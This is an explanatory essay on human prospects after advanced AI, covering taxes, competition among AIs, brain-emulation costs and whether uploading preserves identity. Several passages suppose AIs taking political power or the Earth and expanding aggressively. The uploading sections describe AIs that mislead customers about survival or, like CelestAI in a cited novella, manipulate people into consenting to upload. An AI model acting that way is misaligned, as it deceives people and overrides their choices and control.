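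The comparison with Qatar assumes that people would keep political control, which is in dispute. Qatari citizens receive these benefits because their government, not the migrants, controls the country. Barnett himself expects artificial minds to gain most of the political influence, and AIs with the rights Assadi wants would be in a much stronger position than Qatar's migrants. *Dos Capital* argues that once people have no leverage, any transfer to them is charity.

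Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to do damage. A worker nobody needs could still threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. They don't recommend blackmail, and they hope people can find a less dangerous way to keep a say in lawmaking. But *Dos Capital* predicts that superintelligence will make human threats useless too, and a government with a robot army would have little to fear from protesters.

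Even a willing government would have to collect the money, and higher investment returns would let investors shift their wealth to low-tax countries faster. At a return of 5 per cent a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At 100 per cent, Trammell and Patel point out, it takes a year. They therefore want countries to agree on a worldwide tax on capital. They also suggest taxing large inheritances and giving each newborn child a grant, though *Dos Capital* objects that there may be few inheritances to tax if medicine or uploading stops the rich from dying.

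A tax on land would be harder to escape, since land can't be moved abroad. Today it could raise at most about 5 per cent of income, but it would raise more as land became scarcer. It would also solve the problem of the shrinking share, because people entitled to a tenth of all land rent could always afford to rent a tenth of the land, however high AIs bid the price. This looks like the best way to keep people without assets alive in a crowded economy, if someone is able and willing to enforce it.

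People in poor countries have the weakest prospects. Barnett and colleagues reassure only citizens of rich democracies. Poor countries have been catching up by giving their workers better equipment, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once human work has little value. They consider large payments from rich countries to poor ones even more utopian than a worldwide tax.

### What competition does over time

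Property law and taxes might work at first and then fail as AIs change. According to a pessimistic argument from 2025, most biological humans will be gone within about 10 to 80 years even if most of the optimists' hopes come true. They might die, have too few children, flee into space, or be uploaded without clear consent.

The argument assumes a future in which AIs are fairly kind and people can partly control them. In that future, defensive technology stops dangerous systems from spreading, AIs agree to leave the Earth alone, and something like property law survives. But nobody has found a way to make later AIs keep these values, and no single authority governs the solar system.

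Some AIs will want to copy themselves and expand as fast as possible. Kinder AIs can live beside them while there are unclaimed asteroids. Once everything has an owner, the AIs that expanded fastest will have the most resources and the most descendants, and the Earth will be one of the few places left to take. As with Hanson's uploads, thousands of years of social change could fit into a few calendar years. The author calls the starting assumptions unrealistically optimistic and holds the conclusion with only moderate confidence.

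Competition could also make uploading a necessity rather than a luxury. Running an upload could take far less energy than feeding and sustaining a body, so if energy became expensive enough, some people might only be able to afford to live as uploads. An AI could make an honest profit by selling such a person a scan, and the buyer could agree to it freely, but would starve otherwise.

The pressure against kind AIs may be weaker than the argument suggests. Suppose a kind AI spends 1 per cent of its output on people and therefore expands 1 per cent more slowly than a selfish rival. When the rival has doubled 100 times, the kind AI has doubled 99 times and is half as large. If people took a billionth of its output, the rival would have to double a billion times to gain the same lead. People would take a larger share while industry was still confined to the Earth, so competition should be most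 dangerous early on. Later, a rival might still attack, or a kind AI might accidentally lose its slight preference for people while redesigning itself.

One reader also objected that if an AI can defend its territory against any attacker, slower AIs would lose the race for distant stars but keep what they already had. Another thought the argument relied too much on evolution. This reader pointed out that colonial rulers with ordinary human values took land from weaker peoples, and argued that a few people in control of powerful AIs could do the same to everyone else.

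The most important objection is that superintelligent AIs should be able to see where the competition is heading and agree to stop it. They might inspect one another's code, or merge their goals into a compromise that they all prefer to a wasteful race. One reader would be moderately surprised if they never became able to do this, but thought the timing mattered. An agreement preserves the values that AIs have when they make it, and after even a year of competition, which could be many centuries of subjective time for them, there may be no AIs left that care about people.

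The author concludes that, before aggressive AIs dominate the solar system, people need a permanent safeguard powerful enough to stop any of them and wise enough to let harmless AIs flourish. A critic replied that this requires too much foresight. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 couldn't have planned for nuclear weapons or the internet, and trying to control everything that followed might have done more harm than good. The critic also feared that whoever built the safeguard would misuse its power.

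In the discussion, the author considered sending uploads to every star before the aggressive AIs set out, perhaps with a ten-year lead. With uploads in so many places, some might find a way to protect themselves. The author doubted that people would get such a lead, and worried that the uploads might have to fight the AIs when they caught up, or might create and mistreat simulated minds of their own.

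## What it costs to scan and run a human brain

The largest brain that researchers have fully mapped is a fruit fly's, so every cost estimate for uploading a person is a forecast based on work on much smaller animals.

### From a brain to a working copy

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or say it had no memory of it.

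Making an emulation takes roughly five steps.

| Step | What it involves | How far it has got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve | Chemicals fix the brain at death, and a machine slices it | Reliable for pieces about 1 mm thick, harder for large brains |
| Image | Microscopes photograph the tissue finely enough to show every synapse | Works, but far too slowly for a human brain |
| Trace | Software follows each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes | Finished for whole flies, and for about 2% of the neurons in one cubic millimetre of mouse brain |
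| Infer | Researchers work out how each cell and synapse behaves | Unsolved |
| Simulate | A computer runs all the cells together and connects them to a body | Works for simplified cells, which may be too simple |

Tracing nerve fibres is difficult because small errors add up. A fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, and a single mistake may attach it to the wrong cell.

Inferring how the cells behave is harder still. A wiring diagram, or connectome, shows how many synapses join two neurons. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it doesn't show exactly how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take or how easily the receiving cell fires. Some of this may be visible in the tissue, since larger synapses in the mouse cortex are reliably stronger. Researchers could also calibrate a model against recordings from a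 living brain, but they have never recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and in mice they have reached about 1 per cent.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn the rules that connect structure to behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then apply those rules to mammals. They don't know which details a faithful copy of a brain needs. Hormones, supporting cells and particular proteins might all matter.

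### A fly that eats and grooms itself

The first complete map of an adult fly's brain covers about 140,000 neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its first version. A newer map of a male fly also includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body, and covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something more modest than the fly upload that the company's chief executive appeared to confirm online. When the virtual fly's legs touch sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons in a model built from the fly connectome. It calculates the brain's response over the next 15 milliseconds,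 reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body, and uses it to set speed, turning, grooming or feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

Much of the simulated fly's walking comes from separate controllers rather than from the wiring diagram. Eon's team adapted these controllers from earlier work, and they had already learned to move the legs by imitating real flies. A real fly has over 1,000 command neurons. The team used only a few and chose by hand how strongly they would affect the body. The simulated fly's model of vision hardly influences what it does, and it lacks most of the mechanisms for learning, hunger and hormones.

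Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the upload claim by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. In September, after hobbyists connected the new male fly map to video games, Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". In one of these demonstrations, a fly appeared to play a rhythm game, but the model had been trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others and made little use of visual input.

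The brain model behind Eon's fly is still impressive. Its makers gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, yet the model reproduced the main responses involved in feeding and grooming. Much of a fly's behaviour must therefore come from its wiring. This may be less true of people. Mineault points out that fly brains are very alike and that wiring drives most of what they do, while learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. An upload that lost what the person had learned would be of little use to an employer or the person's family.

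Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly, and the largest piece densely mapped so far is 0.2 per cent of its brain. Current projects aim to map 2 or 3 per cent. Even optimists expect a complete map to take about five years, so Eon would probably have to guess most of the wiring in a mouse model built in 2028. Such a model wouldn't be an emulation by the definition that Zanichelli and colleagues use.

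### The price of a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks the estimate down into about $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing cells by computer, and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, Asimov Press) gives the imaging cost as $200–300 million and the total time as up to 17 years.

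The cost of proofreading depends heavily on wages. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years, so a cost of $7–21 billion implies $70,000–210,000 per person-year. Zanichelli and colleagues say proofreading a mouse brain could cost "upwards of $1 billion", and they mention outsourced proofreaders who earn $10 an hour, or about $20,000 a year. At that rate, 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion, so different assumptions about pay may explain much of the apparent disagreement.

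The imaging figure could be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would need four years, close to Wellcome's five. They also report that such a microscope can cost $1,000–5,000 an hour to run. At that rate, running all 20 for four years would cost between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion.

Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough, because of three inventions:

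- Expansion microscopy soaks brain tissue in a gel that swells to about twenty times its original size. Ordinary light microscopes can then show details that used to require an electron microscope.
- Protein barcodes make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which researchers stain in different colours. If a fibre disappears in a damaged slice, its colours identify it on the other side.
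- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, proposes ways to join up fragments of neurons and checks whether the result has a plausible shape. Its developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times faster on good images.

An 84-fold improvement would reduce $7–21 billion of proofreading to $83–250 million. That could still use up the whole $100 million, so barcodes, which Payne's organisation E11 Bio is developing, would have to remove much of the remaining work. In December 2024 Payne predicted that barcodes would help make a mouse map 100 times cheaper within five years. A hundredth of the full 2023 estimate is $81–221 million, and Schons's figure is near the low end of that range. Payne also predicted that later maps might cost as little as $10 million each.

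E11 Bio has tested its barcodes on part of one region of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that barcoding a whole brain "is not currently possible". A virus has to carry the genes for the barcode proteins into the neurons, and one of the best viruses that can be injected into the blood reaches only 5–20 per cent of brain cells. Neurons also have to make the proteins while they are alive, so an AI would need to treat people before they died, and couldn't use barcodes on an already preserved brain.

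### From a mouse to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. If the cost per neuron stayed the same, the prices would be:

| Basis of the estimate | One mouse | One person | Further fall needed to reach $1,000 a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellcome's 2023 estimate | $8–22 billion | $10–27 trillion | 10–27 billion-fold |
| Schons's forecast | $100 million | $120 billion | 120 million-fold |
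| Payne's lowest price for later maps | $10 million | $12 billion | 12 million-fold |

Scaling by volume would double these prices. Microscopes have to photograph the whole brain, and *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain at about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's.

Scanning eight billion people would take nearly ten million years of the world's present income at $120 billion each, or about a month of it at $1,000 each. A price of $1,000 per brain is about a millionth of a cent per neuron, and no existing method comes close to that. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent fish, a 165-fold improvement in roughly 40 years. At that pace, the cost per brain would take almost another 150 years to fall from $120 billion to $1,000.

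A superintelligence might do it much faster. Payne attributes more than 95 per cent of the cost of current methods to human proofreading, which an AI could take over, but that alone would make a map only about 20 times cheaper. The rest of the fall in cost would have to come from better microscopes and computers, built by automated factories that can also build more factories. Today's fastest electron microscope would take about 190,000 years to image one human brain. The raw images would fill around two zettabytes, an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, so the AI would have to convert them into a compact map and delete them as it went.

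None of this seems physically impossible. Chemically fixed tissue doesn't move, and an AI could photograph many parts of it at once. But industrial growth on Earth wouldn't be enough to make scanning affordable. If the Earth can sustain about a million watts of industry per person, as Shulman estimates, energy use could grow less than a thousand-fold before the planet became too hot. Better technology would have to provide the remaining improvement of at least 100,000-fold, unless the AI moved its industry into space first.

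People who call uploading cheap for a superintelligence assume that it has already made these improvements. That is reasonable for an AI that controls many stars, but doubtful for one that has just taken over the Earth and has a few months before its factories make the planet uninhabitable. Such an AI might have to preserve people's brains and scan them later, since preservation needs no new microscopes.

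### What an upload would use while running

Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second for running an upload in real time. They come from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose full range was 10^15 to 10^30, depending on how much biological detail the copy needed.

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do tasks as well as a human brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his figure.

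He compared four methods, which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) summarises. The first counts neurons and the work each does, and the second looks at how much computing power machines need for jobs that known parts of the brain perform. The third uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and the fourth measures how much information moves around inside the brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10^16 as its preferred figure and explains why estimates differ so much. Counting only the signals between neurons gives a low number, which rises by orders of magnitude if the branches of each neuron and the slow chemical changes around them also count as computation.

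Carlsmith's estimate is lower than Sotala's partly because it is for doing a person's tasks, which is easier than uploading the person. A program can do an accountant's job without her memories of school or the exact timing of signals in her visual system, but an upload of her may need both.

Suppose an AI can do her job with 10^15 operations a second, which one 500-watt chip can supply, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

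| Worker | Operations a second | Chips | Electricity for an hour's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI designed for the job | 10^15 | 1 | 7.5 cents |
| Upload, low estimate | 10^18 | 1,000 | $75 |
| Upload, high estimate | 10^25 | 10 billion | $750 million |

As with Hanson's contract lawyer, competition would push pay down to what the AI costs to run, so even the cheaper upload would earn only a thousandth of what it costs to run. Better chips wouldn't help, because the AI could use them too. To break even, the upload would have to produce 1,000 times as much as the AI, whereas a good accountant may be several times as productive as a poor one.

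The true gap might be smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simplified models of mouse neurons need 0.3 to 4 million operations a second each. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would take between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 26 to 340 times Carlsmith's figure. But they also estimate that each neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Storing the state of a human brain would then fill 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest current chips, which would use $340–675 of electricity an hour at 500 watts each. These models may also be too simple, since the human-scale versions they consider can't form new long-term memories.

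A 2024 simulation from Fudan University is the closest anyone has come to running a human brain. It ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of normal speed. At the same power and price, simulating an hour of brain activity this way would use about $126,000 of electricity. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation is poor evidence of what an efficient upload would cost, because they aimed to show that one of that size could run at all.

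### Making an upload cheaper

Most simulations update every neuron and synapse thousands of times a second, even when they are inactive. Updating them only when a signal arrives could reduce the computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, though the reduction is smaller when many neurons are active at once. Chips that keep memory next to the circuits that use it would also help, because much of the delay in current simulations comes from moving data.

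Engineers could also look for shortcuts in the brain's own methods by testing changes on many copies of an upload. Sotala cites a test problem in production planning that better algorithms made about 43,000 times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. An improvement of that size would more than close a 1,000-fold gap, but it would still leave a gap of about 230,000-fold at the top of the range, where the shortfall is ten billion-fold.

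But the AI would be improving in the meantime. Carlsmith's 10^15 is a guess at what is enough, and Sotala lists an estimate from Moravec of only 10^11. An upload would also be harder to improve than an AI, because nobody designed the brain to be modified.

An upload could probably become competitive if engineers replaced enough of its emulated tissue with efficient software that did the same job. They might start with vision or balance, then replace planning and language. Each replacement would make the upload more like the AI it was competing with, until little of the person was left, as Moravec predicted.

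### Whether uploads or AI will come first

By September 2025, AI had approached, matched or overtaken people at tasks including chess, Go, reading comprehension, software development and parts of mathematics, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. AI has become more capable since then. The most advanced brain emulation of 2026 is of a fly, and it can find food and clean its antennae with the help of controllers that didn't come from the fly's brain. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

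Schons expects that people reading his essay now will probably live to see a human brain running on a computer, in the next few decades but not the next few years. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they ever become possible, but that AI could speed up their arrival by automating the research. PATHFINDER is an early example of such automation, and a superintelligence could presumably do much more. But if AI does the research, uploads are less likely to arrive before AI that can do the same jobs, because the AI that solves the remaining problems of emulation could probably do those jobs already.

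Brain emulation could arrive before superintelligence if governments stopped AI development. Bradley and Saad imagine a worldwide ban on more powerful systems after a series of disasters in the 2030s. Researchers turn to brain emulation instead and try to make the first human emulation in 2080. Bradley and Saad offer this as an illustration, not a prediction. The emulation, Emma, blends scans from thousands of volunteers, and her makers adjust her by trial and error until she can think coherently. They are still far from being able to copy a particular person. So even without superintelligence, the first digital worker based on human brains might not be a copy of any one person.

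Without such a ban, AI that can do most human work will very probably arrive before anyone can upload a person. In that case, by the time Hanson's firms could scan a skilled lawyer, scanning would not be the cheapest way to get a digital one.

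## Whether an uploaded or rebuilt person has been helped or replaced

A firm that scanned a lawyer for her skills would have no reason to care whether the upload was really her, because the upload would do the same work either way. The lawyer would care a great deal, and so would an AI that scanned her out of goodwill. If an AI scans eight billion people before its factories overheat the planet, it has rescued them only if an upload is the same person as the original. Otherwise, it has killed them and made eight billion others who resemble them.

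In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt leaves it to each person to judge whether being uploaded or rebuilt helps or replaces them. That is a reasonable way to count deaths, but people can be wrong about whether they will survive an operation, and philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive this one.

### Whether an upload feels anything

An upload with no experiences would not be a rescued person. Some philosophers hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) argues against this in *Mind Uploading*, using a finer version of Moravec's operation that replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with circuits that work exactly like them. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying that she can see and feel. If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it,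 which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, she would be badly wrong about her own mind while functioning perfectly. Chalmers concludes that she most plausibly stays conscious throughout.

The argument assumes perfect replacements for neurons, which nobody can make. A committed opponent could also accept that the patient would be wrong about her own experience, since the circuits would produce the same words whatever she felt. But Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so it is hard to justify ruling out computers in particular.

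### One scan and two copies

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the one who was scanned. Suppose an AI scans an accountant called Anna, destroying her brain, and starts two copies from the same file. Copy A keeps accounts and copy B lives in a virtual village. Both remember Anna's childhood and believe they are her.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered a case similar to uploading, in which a machine destroys a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thought survival depends on psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. On the version of this theory that allows these connections to have any reliable cause, a later person is Anna if an overlapping chain of them links the two and the chain hasn't branched. Anna's chain has branched, so neither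 copy is Anna. They can't both be her, because A and B are two different people, and A can be in pain when B isn't.

Parfit argues that this loss of identity doesn't matter because, when a person divides, their relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. By this reasoning, if running copy A alone would have been good enough for Anna, the AI has still helped her when it also starts copy B on another computer.

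Parfit admitted that his theory is hard to believe. *A Response* (Parfit, 1987) describes a scanner that leaves the traveller alive on Earth but about to die, while a healthy replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. The theory implies that the traveller has no reason to be concerned. It also implies that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated, which makes replication less impressive as a rescue.

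In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) thinks the traveller dies. Her argument also applies to Anna. If the scan left Anna's brain intact, she would get up and go home, and the two copies would clearly be other people. Whether Anna lives or dies can't change who the copies are, so if the scan kills her, they are still other people, and the AI has killed one person and created two.

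In a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider adds that a person follows a continuous path through space and time, as other physical objects do. Her example is the novel *Mindscan*, whose hero has a brain tumour and pays a company to move him into an android body. After the scan he is still lying in the machine. The android gets his possessions and legal identity, and the company sends the original man to the Moon for the rest of his life. Schneider observes that few people would have bought a scan if the salesman had admitted this. An AI that sold scans would also have a motive to tell its customers that they would survive.

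Her argument fails if who survives can depend on who else is around. On the "closest continuer" theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Anna would then survive if there were one copy, but not if there were two equal copies, because neither would be the closest. Switching on a second computer could therefore end her life, which seems strange, and Chalmers notes that some people reject the theory for this kind of reason. He thinks optimists should instead say that Anna survives as both copies, though it is then unclear which of them should get her house.

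In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like the text of a book. There could then be many instances of a person, just as there are many copies of a novel. But copies of a novel stay the same, while two instances of a person would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences.

| View | If the AI runs one copy | If the AI runs two copies |
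| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological continuity, with any reliable cause (Parfit) | Anna survives | Neither is Anna, but this is about as good for her as surviving |
| Closest continuer | Anna survives | A tie, so probably neither is Anna |
| Survival by division (the reply Chalmers prefers for optimists) | Anna survives | Anna survives as both |
| Continuous physical path (Schneider) | Anna dies | Anna dies |
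| Abstract mind (Goldwater) | One instance of Anna | Two instances of Anna |

Nobody could settle this by trying it, because the copies would say they were Anna whichever view was right.

### Replacing the brain slowly

Chalmers is unsure whether a person would survive a destructive scan and says he would hesitate to have one. He is more confident about gradual replacement. If surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that work identically, he is surely the same man after the first month, and no later replacement looks more dangerous than the first. After 100 months he should still be alive, with no biological brain left. Anyone who thinks one of the steps kills him must explain how such a small change could. Each step could even replace just a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time.

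Schneider uses almost the same procedure to argue the opposite. The patient ends up as new matter in the old pattern, as does the copy made by a scan, and she thinks that copy is someone else. She and Chalmers agree that no critical percentage separates life from death, but he starts from a patient who is clearly alive, while she starts from a replica she considers clearly a different person and reasons backwards. Parfit compares the middle cases to a club that closes and reopens years later with the same name and rules. People can know everything that happened without there being a fact about whether it is the same club. This is probably the best account of the middle cases, though it is hard to accept when the question is whether you will be alive tomorrow.

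A careful AI could offer people gradual replacement, but that would take 100 months, or over eight years, and Greenblatt expects an AI to allow only about a month for getting people to safety. So it would have to shelter their bodies first and operate later. A gradually uploaded Anna would also end up as software, so the AI could copy her, which would raise the question of the two copies again.

Philosophers were divided in 2009 on a closely related question, whether someone survives teletransportation if the machine uses new matter. In a survey of 931 professionals reported by Chalmers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. Among those with a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those with a biological view. The survey didn't ask about uploading. Surviving that also requires a computer to be conscious,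 so support for it may well be lower. Philosophers are also a small and unusual sample of the people an AI might scan.

### What a useful upgrade would change

Augmentation raises the same problem, even though it doesn't require a scan. Schneider suggests that deleting a few bad chess habits might be harmless, but that erasing a childhood, on a psychological view, clearly isn't. Most upgrades fall somewhere in between. To be worth employing alongside machines, Anna would probably need changes to her speed, memory, attention and perhaps motives, and these would affect her in different ways.

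Schneider and Mandik (2018) write in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, roughly ten million times slower than a microprocessor. Running Anna's mind a thousand times faster would mean replacing her neurons, though it needn't change any of her memories or wishes. But she would live through twenty years in about a week. Parfit points out that he has few memories of any particular day twenty years ago, so after a week at work, Anna might know her family about as well as most people know their old classmates.

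Giving a worker perfect recall of tax law would leave her existing memories unchanged. But she might be replaced rather than helped if engineers swapped her hazy recollections for the same standard records every other worker has.

Schneider and Mandik say that people can attend to only about seven items, which they handle slowly and in sequence. An accountant who could follow 7,000 accounts at once would think in a way that no human has, though she might still love the same people. Chalmers believes that a person could survive even a move to a completely different mental architecture if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage.

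Removing motives such as Anna's wish for evenings off or her attachment to her children would directly break psychological connections. A large enough change made without her informed consent would count as death under Greenblatt's definition.

Small changes can also add up. Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's, from one that leaves him unharmed to one that leaves nothing of him. An AI could likewise replace parts of a person with its own software. Suppose each upgrade preserves 90 per cent of Anna's remaining connections to her original self. Parfit's test requires at least half the connections that normally hold from one day to the next, so each upgrade would pass. But after seven upgrades fewer than half of the original connections would remain, and after 44 less than 1 per cent.

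The chain would still be unbroken, so Parfit's criterion would count the result as Anna. But Parfit considers the direct connections more important than the chain, and almost none would be left. It would be more accurate to call the result a new mind with a human origin, although no single upgrade would have made it one.

### Paying for the work or for the person

An AI that upgrades Anna to get more work out of her has little reason to keep any part of her mind that its own software could outperform. The larger the productivity gain, the less of her it would probably need to preserve. It might leave some harmless parts alone, since a childhood memory takes little storage and deleting it takes effort. But time spent missing her children would use hardware that could be used for accounting. Hanson's defence of ordinary human habits would apply only to those that improved her work as an accountant.

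If Anna pays for the upgrade herself, she can ask for a better memory and insist on keeping her attachment to her children. An AI acting out of goodwill could give her the same choice. She is therefore more likely to remain herself if the upgrade is for her benefit than for her employer's.

One reply is that people change enormously anyway. A woman of sixty may share few beliefs or ambitions with the girl she was at ten, yet nobody thinks that growing up killed the girl. If Anna spread her upgrades over a century and lived with each before choosing the next, it is hard to see why this would be worse than growing up. Greenblatt likewise doesn't count it as extinction if well-informed people choose to turn themselves into something very inhuman. This reply is good when the person controls the pace and direction of change, but much weaker for a worker who must accept the next upgrade or lose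 her income.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the usual reasons for wanting to become posthuman conflict with the usual reasons for thinking it possible. People want to become posthuman because they care about surviving into that future, which makes sense only if identity is something deeper than a set of physical and psychological patterns. But they think they could survive the change because they believe identity is just such a pattern. Someone who believes identity is only a pattern, as Parfit did, has less reason to care whether the posthuman is her. She might still be glad that such a mind existed, but the AI could build one from scratch.

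### Whether consent settles it

Greenblatt's test depends on what people would agree to, and a superintelligence could influence that. In the discussion of his notes, one participant imagined an AI that lets people choose between dying, living modestly, and being uploaded into a life perhaps a thousand times better. Most might choose uploading on reflection, but the participant called this ambiguous consent at best. The participant thought most people, with their present beliefs, would consider uploading closer to death than survival, and also wondered about polling the public but was not sure the result would matter.

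Greenblatt agreed that such cases are messy. But he thought it would be natural for an AI with slight goodwill not to upload people who regard it as death unless it had no better option, because keeping their bodies alive takes few extra resources. He added that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates. This is a fair answer if the AI doesn't try to change people's wishes, but it doesn't address an AI that can work out which argument or hardship would make each person agree to be uploaded.

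The novella *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about an AI called CelestAI. According to the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, a company builds CelestAI to run a My Little Pony game and gives it the goal of satisfying everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", with their consent. Such an AI has an economic reason to upload people, since it can satisfy them with far fewer resources in a virtual world than on Earth.

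CelestAI, the AI in the fan fiction, keeps asking people for consent however often they refuse, and accepts a yes given in anger or frustration, according to a reader's commentary on TV Tropes. Another comment there notes that CelestAI can arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, and that those who hold out watch civilisation slowly collapse around them. *MLP*, an essay on the story, reports that about half of readers see it as a utopia and half as a horrifying dystopia.

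*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) says that no AI at the time resembled CelestAI. But the problem with consent doesn't depend on an AI's design. A rule that an AI must ask first protects people only if they can refuse and still live well. The AI would have to leave a habitable place for those who said no, and stop asking them.
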